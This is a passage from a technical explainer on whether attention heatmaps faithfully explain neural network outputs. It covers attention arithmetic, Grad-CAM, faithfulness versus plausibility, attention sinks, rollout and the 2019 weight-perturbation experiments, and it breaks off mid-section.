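# Attention heatmaps as explanations: faithfulness, plausibility and what users gain from them

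## What an attention heatmap shows, and two ways to judge it

An attention heatmap colours the words of a text, or the regions of an image, by the size of their attention weights, which are numbers a neural network computes for every input it processes. Because the weights already exist, the map is easy to make, and people who build or study neural networks often print it beside an output as the reason for that output. If a network labels a film review as negative, the map may show the word "dull" in red. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute, which began in 2019, over whether attention weights can explain a network's outputs.

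Attention weights are best known from transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They argued for it on the basis of speed and translation quality. They mentioned more interpretable models only as a possible side benefit, and included some pictures of the weights in an appendix.

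### From scores to a weighted sum

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or small square patches of an image) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. An attention layer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. It first multiplies each vector by each of three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.

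To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position: it multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. These are the scores. The layer divides each score by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the number of entries in a key, and then applies a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They are the attention weights. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is

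$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In this example, the layer is updating the position of "film" in the phrase "a dull film". The query for that position is (1, 1, 1, 1), so *d<sub>k</sub>* is 4 and the divisor is 2. The steps below use invented keys and values.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
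| a | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| dull | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (−2, 0) |
| film | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 2) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (−2, 0) + 0.245 × (1, 2), or about (−1.09, 0.58). A heatmap of this step shows the weights column but not the values column, so it would colour "dull" strongly, "film" faintly and "a" hardly at all.

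Attention weights apply to positions rather than to words. In later layers, the vector at each position already contains information from its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". If that position gets a high weight, a heatmap will colour only "movie", although the weight also applies to the information from the other two words.

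### From weights to a picture

A transformer repeats this calculation in every attention layer, and each layer runs several copies in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues had six encoder layers with one attention step each, six decoder layers with two each, and eight heads per step, which makes 144 grids of weights for one sentence and its translation. BERT, a widely studied language model, also has 144 heads (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). The vision-language models (which take an image and text and produce text) that *RECAP* (2026) examines have seven to eight billion parameters and hundreds of heads. Such a model also computes new weights for each token it writes, so an answer of twenty tokens produces thousands of possible maps.

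Whoever makes the heatmap must choose among these or combine them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the simplest option first, a separate plot for each head and layer, which tools such as BertViz draw. It also describes Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout, which starts by averaging the heads in each layer. Because part of each vector bypasses the attention step, rollout then mixes each average equally with a grid that links every position only to itself. Finally, it multiplies the resulting grids across all layers. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) considers four ways to pool attention, using either the mean or the maximum over heads, and again over layers.

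Some methods discard part of the attention before producing the heatmap. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) averages over heads, sets all attention to the marker at the start of the sequence to zero, and then averages over layers. The marker has little content but often receives a disproportionate share of the attention, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. Zeroing it makes the rest of the heatmap easier to read but hides how much attention went to an uninformative position.

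The choice of attention heads can change which object a heatmap highlights. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) studied a text-to-image model and compared maps from the 30 heads most relevant to the concept "animals" with maps from the 30 least relevant. The maps from the least relevant heads tended to highlight areas outside the animals. In an example with the word "mouse", the selected heads highlighted only the animal, while a method that uses all heads highlighted two objects.

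Before colouring the weights, makers of heatmaps commonly stretch them to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. The weights in the example above (0.090, 0.665, 0.245) become 0, 1 and 0.27. If the layer had instead spread its attention almost evenly, with weights of 0.325, 0.345 and 0.330, the stretched values would be 0, 1 and 0.25. The two heatmaps would look nearly the same, even though "dull" received two thirds of the weight in the first case and barely more than the other words in the second. For images, the maker also enlarges a coarse grid of patches to the size of the photograph, often with smoothing that turns the squares into soft blobs.

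Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, show how much these choices can change a heatmap. Using one photograph of a terrier and one standard image transformer, they drew maps from different layers and different points within each layer. Most were adaptations of Grad-CAM, a method described below, and some were raw attention weights. They count well over 100 defensible maps for that image and class. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the background, some looked almost inverted and some were nearly blank. Middle layers often gave more convincing pictures than the last one. They point out that researchers could, deliberately or unknowingly, publish whichever map looks best. A heatmap published without an account of how it was made is therefore weak evidence, regardless of what attention weights mean.

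### Two things called "attention map"

Grad-CAM produces pictures that look just like attention heatmaps, from different numbers. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model that passes learned filters over the picture. Each filter (or channel) yields a grid of activations, which records where in the image the filter responded. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets the method out in three steps. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a class score with respect to each channel, meaning how much the score would change if the activations changed slightly. It averages the gradients over each channel to get one importance weight per channel. It then adds up the channels with those weights and keeps only the positive part:

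$$L^{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^{c}A^{k}\right)$$

Here *A<sup>k</sup>* is the grid of channel *k*, *α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* is the average gradient of the score for class *c* over that grid, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula uses no attention weights, and the network does not need an attention layer.

Many authors nevertheless call the result an attention map. *Attention IoU* (2025) does so for Grad-CAM, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classes Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, another gradient method, as "attention-based" heatmaps. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), whose title suggests a study of attention weights, includes gradient methods among the "attention based explanations". In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) defend this wider usage. They define a network's attention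 as its ability to process relevant information selectively, so any heatmap of what influenced the output counts as an attention map. The definition is coherent, but it names the map after what its maker hopes to find, so a reader who sees only the term cannot tell which numbers produced the colours.

The same confusion appears in experiments with people. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) told participants that heatmaps showed the AI's attention while it screened photographs for obesity or drowsiness, but the maps came from Grad-CAM. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), by contrast, distinguishes "explicit" attention, which a model computes as part of its design, from "implicit" attention, which a method such as Grad-CAM infers afterwards.

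From here on, "attention heatmap" means a picture of attention weights, and "attribution map" means a heatmap from any other method, whatever the original authors called it. Heatmaps from methods that multiply attention weights by gradients count as attribution maps, because their colours no longer show the weights themselves.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a neural network is the computation that produced the output. Both terms apply to attention heatmaps and attribution maps.

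An invented example shows how a heatmap can meet one standard, faithfulness or plausibility, but not the other. A newspaper trains a classifier on its film reviews. One critic, who signs as J.M., disliked nearly every film, so the classifier can usually label J.M.'s reviews correctly from either the wording or the signature. It labels this review as negative: "A dull film with a wasted cast. J.M."

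| What the output depended on | What the map colours | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" and "wasted" | "dull" and "wasted" | yes | yes |
| the signature | "dull" and "wasted" | no | yes |
| the signature | the signature | yes | no |
| "dull" and "wasted" | "with" and the full stop | no | no |

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the opposite case, a faithful but implausible explanation, with a weather system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. The explanation convinces nobody, but if the system really works that way, its designer needs to know.

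Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can ask people what they find convincing or compare a heatmap with regions that people marked. For a model that detects pneumonia, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) would call a heatmap plausible if it covers the part of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-made labels, since these record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use.

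Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. A heatmap is meant to show which parts of the input mattered more than others, so one can erase the coloured parts and measure how much the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such tests assume each part contributes independently of the rest. Kadem and Zheng describe how the results can mislead when this assumption fails. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant, even though removing both changes a great deal. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

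Perfect faithfulness is too much to ask, because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes and the two will always diverge on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call for judging faithfulness by degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. This standard seems right for heatmaps too.

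A faithful map can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what the colours mean. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg studied models with two parts: a selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The highlighted words are faithful by construction, because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could signal the answer through the pattern of its highlights, such as their position, regardless of what the words mean. To check, they trained another network to guess the model's decision from the pattern alone. On film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one such model, where chance would give 50%. This shows that the pattern carried information about the decision, but not that the predictor used it.

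### Whether the map helps its reader

Neither faithfulness nor plausibility determines whether a heatmap is useful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to doubt answers that came with coloured punctuation, so the heatmap would improve their decisions despite being completely unfaithful.

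Simulation tests measure what people learn about a model from its explanations by asking them to predict its exact output, even if it is wrong. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed the basic version, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also used a counterfactual version, in which the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited copy of the input. They warn that explanations can give the answer away. For example, explanations from LIME, which scores words by fitting a simple model around one input, include the model's predicted probability. In the basic version, Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on examples they had not seen explained.

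In a failure prediction test, the person guesses only whether the model will answer correctly. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, ran both this test and simulation, which they call "knowledge prediction", on a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers written questions about images. Simulation was much harder because the model had 1,000 possible answers, while failure prediction has only two outcomes. A participant who said "correct" every time would have scored 58% on failure prediction, so a score of 60% would show little skill.

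Asking people whether an explanation is good does not replace these tests. Hase and Bansal had undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics rate explanations, and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. None of the five methods they tested, which included LIME, displayed attention weights, so the finding applies to attention heatmaps only by analogy.

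Many user studies measure trust or reliance instead. Trust is a person's belief that the model is right or reliable, which researchers either ask about or infer. Reliance is acting on the model's advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

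Studies often fail to separate trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan reported that heatmaps increased trust, but they had measured how often people followed the machine. Scharowski and colleagues suggest reserving "trust" for attitudes, which questionnaires measure. They point to an older study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Maehigashi and colleagues divide the behaviour further, using "reliance" when a person hands a task to the AI before seeing its answer and "compliance" when the person accepts an answer already shown. Under the definition above, both are reliance.

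Even people's behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in more than one step, which makes it easier to see whether the AI's advice changed anyone's mind.

### Checking a model with a heatmap

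Whether faithfulness or plausibility matters depends on why someone is checking the model. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a developer who uses highlighted words to separate errors where the model used the wrong part of the input from errors where it used the right part but still reached the wrong conclusion. The two kinds of error need different repairs, and the developer can tell them apart only if the highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a user who does not know the right answer and trusts the model more when the highlights fall where the user expected, which is a response to plausibility. According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), people in user studies of image heatmaps tended to infer from the maps that the AI was correct, which suggests that this habit is common.

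Suppose the newspaper's classifier depends on the signature, but the map colours "dull" and "wasted". The developer sees sensible words in red and approves the system, which then marks J.M.'s first favourable review as negative. A map that coloured the signature would have exposed the fault, but it would also have looked wrong. A developer who judged maps by whether they looked sensible might have blamed the map and kept the classifier.

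## What the mathematics of attention allows a heatmap to say

The developer in the newspaper example needs colours that show how much each part of the input influenced the output, but attention weights do not guarantee this. The reasons come from the attention formula and the way transformers stack attention layers, and most can be shown with simple arithmetic.

### A weight is only half of a contribution

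An attention head multiplies each value vector by its weight, so a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. If one word has weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.08. If another has weight 0.2 and a value vector of length 3, it contributes a vector of length 0.6. A heatmap would colour the first word four times as strongly as the second, although the second contributed more than seven times as much.

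Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this argument into a method. After the weighted sum, a head multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. Applying that matrix to each value vector before the sum gives the same answer. If *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the value vector of token *j* after this step, and *α<sub>i,j</sub>* is the weight on token *j* when the head updates position *i*, the output is

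$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

They proposed measuring each token by the length of the product *α<sub>i,j</sub> f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) instead of by the weight alone. In the earlier example of "a dull film", if we leave out the extra matrix, the value vectors have lengths of 1, 2 and 2.24. The products have lengths of 0.09, 1.33 and 0.55, so "dull" still scores well above the other two words and the heatmap hardly changes.

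Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT to see how much the correction matters. Within a head, the length of *f*(*x*) typically varied by about 22% around its average, though in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For ordinary words, length and weight were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. So an ordinary word with three times the weight of another will usually contribute more.

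For the separator marker that BERT places after each passage, however, the correlation was −0.69, so the heads that put the most weight on the marker tended to have the shortest vectors for it. These short vectors explain why changing the marker's very large weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, as earlier researchers had noticed. Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones, while the weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. BERT apparently reduces the influence of common words through their values, which a heatmap leaves out.

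Length is still an imperfect measure because it doesn't account for direction. In the "dull film" example, "dull" moves the first entry of the output down by 1.33 and "film" moves it up by 0.25, so the two partly cancel. A long contribution may also point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

### Different weights can give the same output

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. One heatmap would colour the middle word most strongly and the other would colour the two outer words most strongly, but every later step of the network would receive the same number.

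Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this happens in general. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output, together with its value vectors, leaves only one possible set of weights. Let *T* be the table whose rows are the transformed value vectors, and let *a* be the row of weights for one position. Another row of weights, *a* + *ã*, gives the same output and still adds up to 1 if

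$$\tilde a\,T=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \tilde a_j=0$$

In the example, *ã* = (1, −2, 1) meets both conditions, and adding half of it to (0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). With *n* tokens and value vectors of *d<sub>v</sub>* entries, there are at least *n* − *d<sub>v</sub>* − 1 independent directions of this kind. Alternatives therefore exist whenever

$$n-d_v>1$$

The 1 comes from the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Without it, any text with more tokens than *d<sub>v</sub>* would be enough. The weights must also stay above zero, but softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is always possible. When one token has almost all the weight, most steps must be tiny to keep the other weights above zero.

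The value vectors in BERT have 64 entries per head, so for any text of 66 or more tokens, different attention weights can give the same head output. In a text of 512 tokens, a common length for question answering, the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without changing that output. A short film review has no such alternatives if its value vectors are independent of one another.

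This proof covers only the second half of the calculation, in which the head combines values using weights it already has. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. With 64 entries per key, the table of scores for a text can have at most 64 independent rows, which rules out many weight patterns. They trained a classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each using Brunner and colleagues' method. The head could not have produced the table of scores needed for any of these alternatives.

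Random alternatives are a weak test because better-chosen ones might succeed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that the weights are prone to be non-unique. But the problem is smaller than the first proof suggested, and it can be avoided. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a variant with value vectors of 512 entries, which makes the weights unique for much longer texts. With keys of 64 entries, this variant classified 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design.

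Brunner and colleagues suggested changing the map instead of the model. They subtract the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to the raw weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but the difference grew as texts got longer. The large weights on the separator marker in the middle layers disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from the lengths of the vectors.

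Effective attention is hard to interpret. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These weights still give an output of 2, but they add up to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative. The third word gets the most colour, even though its weight in the first case was zero. The method gives a unique set of weights, but they no longer show how the head divided its attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, "efficient" attention, which is also unique but keeps the weights non-negative and summing to 1.

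A separate question is whether the existence of alternative weights discredits the ones a model actually used. Researchers have argued over this mainly through experiments on text models.

### Positions that no longer hold one word

As described earlier, each position also carries information from neighbouring words, so a heatmap can colour the wrong word. Suppose an early layer copies information about the signature "J.M." into the position of "dull". If a later layer gives that position a high weight because of the signature, the map will colour "dull". A reader could then wrongly conclude that the word "dull" influenced the decision, even though the map shows the weights accurately.

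Brunner and colleagues measured how much of its own word each position in BERT retained. They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input word, and expressed the results as shares. The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word had the largest share at 30% of positions. Even so, a simple learned transformation could recover 93% of the original words from the last layer's vectors. A vector's position therefore still identifies its original word well, but gives little indication of what else the vector contains.

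Attention is also not the only route into the next layer. Each transformer layer adds the old vector at a position to the result of the attention step, an arrangement called a residual connection, and then usually rescales the sum (layer normalisation). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated how much of each new vector came from other positions. The answer for BERT depended heavily on how much of the layer they included:

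| What the calculation includes | Average share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Weights and the residual connection, counted as equal halves | 48.6% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the measured size of the residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

In the full calculation, less than a fifth of a position's output comes from its neighbours, though the figure ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers. The weights alone suggest that almost all of it does. A heatmap of one layer can't show how much comes from neighbours, because it shows how the attention step divided its weight and not how much that step mattered.

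Brunner and colleagues found heavy mixing after one layer, while Kobayashi and colleagues found little mixing in a typical layer, partly because they measured it differently. Brunner and colleagues add up the separate effects of all the other words, so many small effects make a large total. Kobayashi and colleagues add the contributions from other positions together before measuring the length of the sum, so contributions in opposite directions cancel. They also leave out the feed-forward step, a further calculation that each layer applies to every position separately. The exact amount of mixing is therefore uncertain, but both studies are evidence against treating an attention weight in a late layer as the influence of one word.

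### Attention sinks

Softmax forces the weights in every head to add up to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant to the head's learned function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a widely discussed explanation in which the surplus weight collects on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. If such a token has a short value vector, the head can put most of its weight there and add almost nothing to the output. A weight of 0.9 on the sink still has an effect, because it leaves only 0.1 for all the other tokens together. The high weight indicates that the head did little, but a reader of the heatmap will take it to mean that the sink was important.

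Su and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies and report sinks in older language models such as BERT, current large language models, image transformers and vision-language models. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In images, sinks are typically patches of plain background. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even when the text consists of random tokens, so their position reveals little about how a model handled a particular input.

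In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) measured how much attention content-free image patches receive in two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B. The models transcribed text from 160 video frames, and the attention to image patches was averaged over all heads in the last four layers. Two or three content-free patches per image received 41% of this attention in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one. In the median image, one of these patches had the highest weight for 98% to 100% of the tokens the model wrote.

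A heatmap of such weights would show almost nothing except the sinks. The images had a median of 944 patches. If two sinks shared 41% of the attention equally, each would have about 20%, while the average remaining patch would have about 0.06%. On a colour scale stretched from 0 to 1, that average patch would be at 0.003.

Sinks can also distort comparisons between models. Tang and Shin fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to read blurred text, and in a preliminary version of their work the training seemed to spread attention more widely over the image. The effect appeared only when they did not separate the sinks from the other patches. With the sinks removed, the patch with the highest weight in the original models lay on the word the model was writing 34% to 41% of the time, against about 2% by chance, for words that a separate text-recognition program could also find in the image. A map without sinks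 can therefore show where the text was, though this result does not establish that the model needed those patches.

Whoever draws a heatmap can choose to leave sinks out of it, and researchers are also working on removing sinks from the model itself. Su and colleagues describe gated attention, which adds an input-dependent control that can reduce a head's output directly, so the head has less need of a sink.

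### Repairs and what they assume

Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors corrects for attention sinks and short vectors within one layer. It counts longer contributions as more important, whatever their direction, and it does not trace vectors that mix information from several words back to the input words.

Attention rollout addresses the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the network as a set of paths from the input words up to a position in the last layer. If *W<sub>l</sub>* is the grid of head-averaged weights in layer *l*, and *I* is the identity grid, which links each position only to itself and stands for the residual connection, the procedure described earlier is:

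$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad \tilde A_L=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Take two words, "dull" and "film", and two layers. In the first layer, suppose the position of "dull" has weights of 0.6 on "dull" and 0.4 on "film", and the position of "film" has 0.8 and 0.2. Mixing with the identity gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). In the second layer, the position of "film" has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which become 0.15 and 0.85. Information from "dull" can reach the final vector for "film" by two paths. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, rollout multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the products:

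$$0.15\times0.8+0.85\times0.4=0.46$$

The share of "film" is 0.54. A heatmap of the second layer alone would have given "dull" only 0.3.

Attention flow, the second method of Abnar and Zuidema, uses the same paths but treats each number as the capacity of a pipe. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final position. A path carries no more than its narrowest pipe, so "dull" scores 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55 and "film" scores 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. The scores need not add up to 1, and flow takes much longer to compute than rollout. Flow has one theoretical advantage. Bibal and colleagues report Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's result that attention flows are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs, whereas raw attention weights are not.

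Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead. The correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all close to zero. Rollout and flow may therefore have done well on verbs largely because the model was small and one noun usually determines the answer.

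Rollout makes strong assumptions. It gives the attention step and the residual connection equal weight, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the share from other positions is well below half. It ignores value vectors and the feed-forward steps, and it assumes that information from different words adds up from layer to layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of what attention passes between positions, not of how the vectors change. Flow shares most of these assumptions.

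In models that write text, each position can attend only to earlier positions, so the first tokens accumulate weight through every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods will be biased towards those tokens unless the user corrects for this. The first token is also the usual attention sink, which makes the bias worse.

Rollout also produces the same map for every answer. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) raised this objection in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and added that rollout does not distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Their own method starts with the score of one chosen answer and distributes it backwards through every part of the network.

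A simpler version multiplies attention by gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, take the gradient of the chosen answer's score, *y<sub>t</sub>*, with respect to each attention weight. They multiply this gradient by the weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A}\odot A\right)^{+}\right],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

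The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and *R* is the table of scores. *R* starts as the identity matrix, so each token initially depends only on itself, and the second formula updates it at every self-attention layer.

Suppose a head gives "cast" a weight of 0.6 and "wasted" a weight of 0.2. Raising the weight on "wasted" would raise the score for "negative" at a rate of 3, while raising the weight on "cast" would lower it at a rate of 1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.6 for "wasted" and −0.6 for "cast", so the method colours only "wasted", although "cast" had three times the weight. As *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out, the gradient accounts for everything after the attention step, including the nonlinear calculations that rollout omits.

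The main assumption is that the effect of a very small change shows how much a token contributed. This can fail when the network already gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that small changes make no difference. The gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone, but softmax cannot raise one weight without lowering others. Finally, the method drops negative products, so the heatmap omits words that counted against the answer.

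Rollout and flow use only attention weights, so their maps are still attention heatmaps. Maps that also use gradients or the lengths of value vectors count as attribution maps, and a good result for one of them is not evidence for raw attention weights as explanations.

### How often a map misleads

These arguments show that an attention heatmap can mislead, but not how often real heatmaps do. The invented head had vectors of length 0.1 and 3, whereas in BERT the lengths for ordinary words mostly stay within about a fifth of their average. The review "A dull film with a wasted cast. J.M." is far shorter than 66 tokens, so the proof about alternative weights would not apply to it in BERT. Mixing and sinks could still affect its map, but we can't tell from the formulas whether they would change which word has the strongest colour, or whether that word decided the label.

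Which parts of a model drive its behaviour depends on the trained network and the input, and cannot be determined by looking at more attention weights. Kadem and Zheng regard attention maps as a useful source of hypotheses, but argue that only intervention, such as removing a head and measuring what changes, can identify those parts.

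## Experiments that change the attention weights of text models

Researchers can test whether an attention weight influenced a prediction by changing the weight and seeing whether the prediction changes. Three papers from 2019 reported such tests on text classifiers, and they are still the starting point for the debate over attention heatmaps.

Most of the classifiers contained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward as it goes. These networks read each text in both directions, so the vector at any position could hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then gave each position *t* a weight *α<sub>t</sub>*, and the classifier computed its prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors *h<sub>t</sub>*:

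$$\hat y=\sigma\left(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here *θ* is a set of learned numbers and *σ* turns the result into a probability. The classifier produces one set of attention weights per text, so drawing the heatmap doesn't require choosing among hundreds of attention heads.

### Comparing and rearranging the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained classifiers for seven two-way tasks, such as judging film reviews or finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They also studied question answering and natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

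For the comparison they used two other measures, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and 0.4 means that about 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

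The table gives the average tau between attention weights and each measure, with one figure for each of the two classes.

| Task | Recurrent model, gradient | Recurrent model, leave-one-out | Model without mixing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Single sentences (SST) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
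| Diabetes | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.77, 0.77 |

The last column gives results for a simpler model in which each vector represents only its own word. Agreement was much higher in that model, so much of the mismatch probably arises because the recurrent network mixes information from different words.

Weak agreement does not show which measure is wrong. Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, and they admit that any threshold for a "strong enough" correlation is subjective. But these two measures correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

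To test the second prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text among its positions 100 times, kept the vectors fixed and recorded the median change in the output. Many of the outputs barely changed, even for texts in which one word held most of the weight. In one negative film review, the attention heatmap highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

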